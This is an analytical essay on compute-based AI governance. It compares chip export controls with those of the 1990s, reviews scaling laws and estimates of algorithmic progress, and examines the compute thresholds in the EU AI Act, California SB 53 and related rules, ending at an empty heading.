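The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies today's controls on advanced chips on familiar grounds, citing their use in weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance. In the 1990s, however, the government mainly licensed complete computers and let most processors go freely, which let users build fast clusters from unrestricted parts. As Reinsch told the Senate, "the secret here is the chips, it's not the box". Controlling the chips makes such clusters harder to build, though a developer can still combine many slower chips that fall below the limit.

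Concentrated manufacturing makes chip exports only somewhat easier to control. Nearly all the important microprocessors of 1995 also came from American companies or their licensees, but the US government had little control over where they went because they were built into millions of office computers and sold through dealers who did not know the final user. AI chips are easier to control mainly because most of them go into a small number of large data centres.

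The biggest change since the 1990s is in the number of chips each application needs. Five of the processors expected in late 2000 would together have exceeded the 28,000 MTOPS limit, so a smuggler could have carried enough computing power to break the limit in one suitcase. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, so a few dozen diverted ones would be of little use for it. Training also needs the fast links that early clusters lacked. Small groups of chips are still useful for running a finished model for many users, which is more like the independent jobs that clusters did well. The large numbers also make chips harder to track. Computer makers thought they would lose track beyond a few thousand units, and a single cluster of 20,000 chips is already far above that, which is a reason to track data centres rather than individual chips.

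Foreign alternatives are a bigger problem for export controls now than they were in the 1990s. Back then, American mass-market products overtook the performance limits, and foreign supercomputers hardly mattered. Even so, restrictions encouraged countries to develop substitutes. India got a Cray for its weather bureau in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by such conditions and by high prices, Indian institutes built their own parallel machines from commercial chips. Chinese developers today can use Huawei's chips in place of American ones.

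The pace of improvement matters most when the goal is to protect a fixed capability. A weapons calculation of a given size never needs a faster computer than it did the first time, and better software gradually lets it run on slower ones. The lower bound therefore eventually passes the computing power the calculation needs, as it would for any fixed AI capability. If a government only wants to keep a rival behind the leaders, the upper bound can continue to rise with the leaders' training compute.

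## How closely capability follows training compute

Every compute-based control relies on the link from training compute to capability, which is b in the equations above. In the 1990s, researchers could ask weapons designers for the smallest computer that would run a given calculation. Nobody can give such a figure for an AI capability in advance, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and the compute needed to match any earlier model keeps falling.

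### From loss to test scores

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how bad the predictions are. Loss falls very regularly as training grows. Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used formula for this in 2022, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of model parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more data or both. If the developer increases the two in the right proportion, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute, a relationship called a scaling law. Each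 tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about the same fraction of what is left of that part.

Results on actual tasks are less regular. Scores stay near zero while a test is far too hard for the models, rise quickly over some range of training compute and then level off near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that compute predicts benchmark scores only moderately well, and that the fit depends on how researchers score the task. A regulator could therefore forecast a planned training run's loss much better than the model's ability to break into a computer network.

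### How much of the difference compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from methods statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted this equation:

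log-odds of score = constant + β × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The period effect covers improvements that all developers share, the developer effect covers a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the model. The estimate of β, the increase in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, is 0.79. A model that scores 50% would therefore score about 69% with ten times the compute and about 31% with a tenth.

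Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and about 45% among major developers. Much of the rest comes from differences between individual models. Even within one company, the more efficient models got over 40 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones.

Compute matters far more at the frontier. The best score in the data rose from 30.2%, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and developer advantages 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficient use of compute, by OpenAI's own standards, subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance, and that progress there may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

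That share is probably too high. The calculation uses growth in frontier compute of about 5,000-fold in roughly two years, and both the starting point and the endpoint inflate that figure. Llama 2 70B is a low starting point, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which took about 25 times as much compute. At the other end, the study relies on outside estimates for large proprietary models and puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed would need more than four years to do that much computation. If the true figure were a twentieth as large, compute would still account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 at the same β. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these outside estimates, and compute remained the largest source of frontier gains. They left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,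 and including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute.

### A better model from less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known exception to the rule that better models take more compute to train. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Yet GPT-5 was clearly better. It scores 2.65 on a scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. That gap is as large as a typical year of frontier progress.

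The explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. They then found ways to train models to reason at length, which made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more specialised data and more time, and its competitors were already ahead in coding.

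This case is weaker evidence against compute controls than it looks. The saving was large because post-training had previously used so little compute, and a developer can't keep multiplying that amount for long before it becomes large too. Epoch AI expected this to happen within little more than a year, and training compute to start growing again. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Although a threshold based on the final run would have placed GPT-5 below the weaker GPT-4.5, a limit on OpenAI's total chip supply would still have restricted GPT-5's development.

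### Measuring algorithmic progress

GPT-5 is one example of algorithmic progress, which researchers usually measure by how many times less compute a fixed capability needs each year. If methods become three times as efficient, a training run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and researchers say its effective compute has tripled.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reimplemented 15 image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet, a model from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it originally had, which meant that efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such estimates depend heavily on which test and which score researchers choose. Better methods seem to matter little when early models can reach the chosen score with somewhat more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all the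 progress when the score is so hard that early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and others, adds time to the scaling law instead. It replaces model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially over time, as if the same model kept getting larger and the same data more plentiful. Fitted to language models from 2012 to 2023, the law implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement a year. This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

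*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a different approach. Write s for the slope of capability against compute and q for the quality of the methods:

capability = s × ln(compute) + q

Ho and colleagues estimated s within three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each family in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. At that slope, q for frontier models rose by 0.297 a year, so the required compute fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Small errors in s change this factor a lot because s is the denominator in the exponent. If q rises by 0.30 a year, a slope of 0.20 gives a factor of 4.5 and a slope of 0.12 gives 12. The study estimated s from only twelve models, and its full range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

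The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, the paper finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their compute over time. The median line gives a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and a weighted average gives about 57-fold. The individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

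| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods all developers share, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 (7.5 over the period) | |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (author's 80% interval) |
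| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The MIRI analysis measures catch-up, or how quickly someone can match an existing model with less compute. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is possible, can copy published methods and can distil the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so they overstate the total saving.

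The catch-up figures are also noisy. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in the data to reach one capability level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, though methods had not improved that much in a week. A critic suspected that a few wasteful models such as Grok 3 were inflating the estimate. MIRI's author reran the numbers without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and partly because the analysis does not count the extra compute that reasoning models use on each answer.

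The benefit of better methods may itself depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares small models built with old and new designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from all the improvements studied exceeds 20,000-fold. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, which both help more at larger scale, account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. The largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation is a long one. If it is roughly right, much of what researchers record as progress in methods came from developers using a few good methods with ever more compute.

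Epoch AI takes this argument seriously but does not think it explains everything. In the year before its analysis, capabilities improved even though training compute grew little, and better training data explains that improvement more easily. Its best guess of tenfold a year therefore includes improvements in data as well as algorithms.

### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP of training compute in year 0, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, to 10^25/g^t after t years. The last column below shows how long that training would take on 100 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. A cluster of that size is well below the 760-chip limit in the remote-access rule of November 2026.

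| g | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10^25 | 10.7 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 144 days |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 18 days |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1 day |

At g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses new models with this capability almost as soon as the law takes effect. Three years later, training one still requires a substantial cluster at g = 3, but a small company could do it over a weekend at g = 16. A single H100 could eventually train such a model in a year or less. This becomes possible after about 6.3 years at g = 3, 3.9 years at g = 6 and 2.5 years at g = 16. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two resulting problems for regulators: they must keep lowering the threshold, and developers can increasingly train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

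The calculation assumes that g is constant and the same for every capability, and neither is likely. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Nobody has comparable figures for the capabilities that worry governments most, such as helping to design a pathogen. The table also leaves out cheaper hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At g = 3, the compute needed for a capability would then fall 27-fold in three years, and its cost about 59-fold.

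### How long a cut delays a developer

Chip controls try to reduce the compute that a particular developer can use. Suppose that the developer's effective compute would grow G-fold a year, and that a control divides its compute by k once, after which growth continues at the old rate. It catches up with where it would have been after d years, where G^d = k. The delay is therefore:

d = ln k / ln G

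The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplying this by threefold annual progress in methods gives G = 15. A tenfold cut in compute then delays capability by ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately cautious G of 10, while the higher estimates of algorithmic progress imply a much larger G.

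| G | Basis | Delay from halving compute | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cautious estimate | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 15 | Compute 5×, methods 3× | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 30 | Compute 5×, methods 6× | 2.4 months | 8.1 months |
| 80 | Compute 5×, methods 16× | 1.9 months | 6.3 months |

The delay depends much less on g than the erosion figures do. Raising g from 3 to 16 divides the compute needed to match an old capability after three years by about 150, but it shortens the delay caused by a tenfold cut in compute only from ten months to six. Small cuts cause little delay at any of these rates. If the November rule ended half of China's remote access, the average loss would be an eighth of China's compute. A developer that lost that share would fall behind by about two and a half weeks at G = 15.

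These figures assume that the developer's largest training run shrinks in proportion to its total compute. The developer can protect that run by cutting experiments or serving fewer customers, which shortens the delay at first. The formula also covers only a one-off loss. If a control stopped a developer's compute from growing, the developer could progress only through better methods. If methods improved threefold a year, it would need about two and a half years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in one. Stopping compute growth is therefore far more powerful than a single cut, provided that the government can keep it up.

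### Old capabilities spread while leaders move on

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two consequences of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the developers with the most compute, can train a better model with the same compute.

Suppose one developer can use 10^24 FLOP and another 10^26, and methods become ten times as efficient. The smaller developer can now match a model that used to take 10^25 FLOP. The larger developer has the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP under the old methods, a level nobody had reached, and still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the smaller one. That advantage grows if some methods work better at large scale, and shrinks if the smaller developer can distil the larger one's models.

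When governments want to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, someone has already reached it, so the access effect matters most and the fast catch-up rates apply. Compute controls can then only delay the spread, perhaps not by much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Governments could use the delay to prepare defences, such as patching software or improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

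Governments have a better chance of influencing who leads, because the performance effect keeps the leading position expensive. How fast the frontier moves depends on methods as well as compute. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, and it would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if methods improved but compute stayed fixed. By this estimate, a complete freeze on training compute would roughly halve the pace of progress. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, it would slow progress considerably more.

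### Whether compute also limits the search for better methods

Both calculations treat progress in methods as independent of compute, but researchers need compute to test ideas. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other innovations work only on larger models. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort, so experiments at that size could not have shown the method's value.

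*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. But researchers who expected a long freeze in compute would switch to looking for methods that suit small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Past progress, made while compute was growing, may therefore understate what they could find.

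AI systems that do AI research could also weaken a compute freeze. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a developer with a fixed number of chips and human researchers whose AI systems gradually take over research tasks. Progress feeds on itself and keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether this happens, more than all the other inputs combined. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which a freeze would limit, so 49% is probably too high for a developer under strict compute controls.

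If experiments do matter, a lasting cut in compute delays a developer by more than the simple delay formula suggests. Suppose the developer with G = 15 suffers a tenfold cut, and having fewer experiments also slows its progress in methods from threefold to twofold a year. Its effective compute then grows tenfold a year instead of fifteenfold, and the initial delay of ten months lengthens by almost two months every year, to nearly sixteen months after three years. The developer can avoid some of this loss by copying methods published by rivals with more compute, but Mertens and colleagues found that a meaningful part of the gains in efficiency is proprietary.

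## Compute thresholds in law: what is counted and what follows

Lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and several American states have used fixed amounts of training compute to decide which models need closer attention, even though the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws and sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model will exceed the threshold must estimate the compute, notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, and can be fined for neglecting them.

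### Estimating the compute

Developers reserve large numbers of chips before training, so they know in advance roughly how much computation a model will take. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for an estimate before the large pretraining run begins. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

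The standard estimate of training compute for a dense language model, which uses every parameter to process every token, is 6 × parameters × training tokens, the formula used in scaling laws.

The 6 comes from the two passes through the model during training. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula should include only these active parameters.

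Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.6 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the EU limit. If post-training adds another 5%, the total comes to about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer has to notify the Commission. Meta's Llama 3 405B is well above the limit. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts it at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

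A developer can instead calculate training compute from its hardware use, using the earlier formula for training time. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. At that rate, 4,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days, but at the 30% of peak assumed in earlier calculations they would need about 97. The developer knows what share of peak speed its chips reached. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run would have to guess, and assuming 50% when the true share was 30% would overestimate the compute by two-thirds.

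The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a model with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could actually exceed the limit. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider the exact method of measurement unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals little more than two months of growth. This error matters for a model close to the limit, but not for identifying the largest runs.

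The Commission counts operations equally at every precision, whereas TPP gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. If a chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a developer reaches the EU threshold in half the time by training in 8 bits instead of 16, although the chip's TPP is the same in both modes.

### What goes into the total

Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly changes the parameters, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. It also includes generating private synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If it merges the parameters of several models, it must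 add up their training compute.

The Commission leaves out several other uses of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly available, because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text
- testing a model without improving it
- experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something
- training the larger "teacher" model in distillation
- training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning

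Leaving out experiments makes the total easier to calculate for a single model, but also makes the total a poor guide to what the model cost to develop.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pretraining, including after release, as work on the same model, so the developer can't restart the count by renaming an improved version. An outside company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU limit itself. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Hardly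 any outside modification would therefore meet this test, however much it changed the model's behaviour. For example, the researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for $200 would have been far below the one-third mark.

### Notification and the right to object

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has exceeded or will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it. A developer whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total in case later training takes it over the threshold.

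The law presumes that a model above the limit has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can challenge this by submitting benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the challenge. The developer cannot use safety measures to argue for an exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none.

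This right to object becomes more useful as the most advanced models improve. The limit stays at 10^25 unless the Commission changes it, so the developer of a model only slightly over the limit should find it easier each year to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission also takes into account how far the model exceeds the limit. It can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Developers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months.

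### What each rule requires

The AI Act also has a lower threshold. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model. Narrow systems, such as a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP, do not. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models outside the higher class are exempt from the documentation duty.

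American rules have used a limit of 10^26 operations for general models, ten times the higher of the EU's two limits. Executive Order 14110 had a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

| Rule | Compute limit | Further condition | Main duties above the limit | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
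| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, but the developer can contest the classification | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and its hardware | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | None | Report planned and current training, security of the weights and results of safety tests | Revoked |
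| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

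Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue condition. Such conditions exempt small companies from paperwork, but they can also exempt a developer that has raised billions from investors and sells very little. In California, developers below the revenue limit still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, as the EU does towards its own threshold.

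None of these rules limits how much compute a developer may use or how capable its model may be. A developer that plans to use 10^27 FLOP has the same formal duties as one that plans to use slightly more than the threshold. The rules may still affect what reaches users: a developer that has to reduce the risks it finds might delay a release, remove a feature or have its model refuse certain requests, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. But they mainly affect what regulators know. Heim and Koessler think a threshold should give regulators information about dangerous models and make companies pay for a proper study of the risks. They would also allow precautionary safety measures above the threshold, if developers could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

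### Enforcement in the EU

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now examine models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

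The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the Commission has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers only when those fail. In late August 2026 the Commission sent information requests about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Such a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the answers in October and did not name the companies.

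### Training compute that a simple total weighs badly

When officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and total training compute was a reasonable guide to capability. In a 2025 joint article with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that the total was no longer a reasonable guide. It counts every operation equally, but reinforcement learning for reasoning can raise a model's scores far more per operation than further pretraining.

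OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was probably built on GPT-4o. Its strongest version scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Adding 10% to a model pretrained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would bring its total to only 8.8 × 10^24. The score gains overstate the effect of training alone, since o1 also uses more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

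Compute for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months. As it becomes a larger share of training compute, a regulator that counts it, as the EU does, is less likely to miss a model than one that counts only pretraining.

Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it took compute equal to about a quarter of the model's pretraining budget, though Epoch AI considers this an extreme case. The EU counts such compute if the data are private, whereas the 2023 American order did not count it. Some newer methods are harder to classify. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used AI models to create practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking criteria, and a regulator would have to decide how much of that work contributed to the model's capabilities.

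Distillation within a company creates a larger gap. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth. Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter teacher with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data for a student model. Generating the data takes only forward passes, or about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If training the student takes another 7 × 10^24, the student's official total is 7.8 × 10^24, which is below the limit. That total leaves out the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. The developer has separate duties for the teacher if it puts the teacher on the EU market, but it may sell only the student.

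Reward models are a similar omission. Developers may have a model generate millions of answers to train a reward model, and the quality of the reward model's scores strongly affects what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Compute spent when the model runs

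A developer can also improve results after training. By the same forward-pass estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it instead makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. The model's official training compute stays the same, even if the developer also gives it a web browser or a place to run code. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without.

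*Beyond Training* compares the EU limit, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them attaches duties to inference compute. The paper suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 FLOP in one that uses more compute for each answer. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, so nobody can use it to calculate how many models a threshold misses.

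The EU duties cover more than training, although inference does not trigger them. Once a model is in the higher class, its developer must assess and reduce risks for as long as the model is in use. That should include risks from what users can do with the model when they give it tools and plenty of time. The gap is mainly for models that stay below 10^25 FLOP and become dangerous only with heavy inference, which the Commission would have to notice and designate individually.

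The paper also rates twenty ways to govern inference directly, through monitoring, verification or enforcement. Major AI or cloud companies already use the technology behind fifteen of them commercially, but that does not mean these methods would withstand a determined opponent. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. The ratings are largely one author's judgement. A second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

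Monitoring inference would also be more intrusive than monitoring training. A large training run involves one customer using thousands of chips for weeks. Inference consists of a huge number of short requests, and checking them can reveal what individual people are asking. This is a strong practical reason to keep training compute as the trigger, even where inference accounts for much of a model's capability.

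### A first filter or a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. Cohere, which develops AI models itself, summarised her argument for policymakers. Hooker argued that training compute does not determine capability, because developers can also improve a model with better data, designs and post-training. She added that capability does not determine risk, which depends on the training data, the safety work and where people use the model. Thresholds work in medicine and aviation, she argued, because what they measure has a clear and well-tested relation to the harm. Cohere also warned that developers might game a FLOP limit and that regulators might neglect problems with existing models.

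Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by number of parameters, not by training compute. Cohere notes that Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But a small model that beats a larger one may have had more training for its size. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens, while another has 3.8 billion parameters and took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

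Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder one of risk. They still defend it as a first filter, because regulators need something they can apply cheaply before training begins, when there is no model to test and nobody knows how many users it will have. Models above the threshold would then undergo proper tests, and the results would decide which safety measures they need. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added in 2024 that without such a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, and start-ups would suffer most. Experts advising California took a middle position in June 2025, saying that lawmakers should not use compute thresholds alone.

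Events since then support Hooker's claim that the relation between compute and risk is unstable. Heim and Koessler thought it might weaken gradually, but reasoning training changed it within about a year. Transformer had suggested a limit between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5. That proposal assumed that the best models would still be the ones with the most compute, a pattern that GPT-5 probably broke.

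Heim and Koessler's advice on what to count has held up least well. They wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning took so little compute and partly because developers repeat it so often. But they already knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so the small amount it used was a poor reason to ignore it. That reason is even weaker now that developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler were right, however, that no scaling law justified adding pretraining and post-training compute together, and Epoch AI's comparison of o1 and GPT-4o illustrates the problem.

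Cohere also predicted that existing models were unlikely to reach the limits. For the EU limit, this was probably wrong even then, since outside estimates put GPT-4 above that limit before Cohere published its prediction. By 2026 critics were making the opposite complaint, that the limit covered too many models. Both complaints support Hooker's view that a fixed number goes out of date, but not her broader case against using compute.

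The argument for compute as a first filter has held up better. Compute still explains much of the difference between frontier models and weaker ones, and most of the proposed alternatives can't be measured before training. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned in 2024 whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. His change of course shows that compute is hard to replace, though it doesn't show that the law works. A low threshold such as the EU's will increasingly catch models that are no longer exceptional, while a threshold of 10^26 is more likely to miss a capable model that was trained efficiently. The EU therefore needs its powers to exempt models above its threshold and designate others below it if the threshold is to work as a filter.

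### Behaviour near the limit

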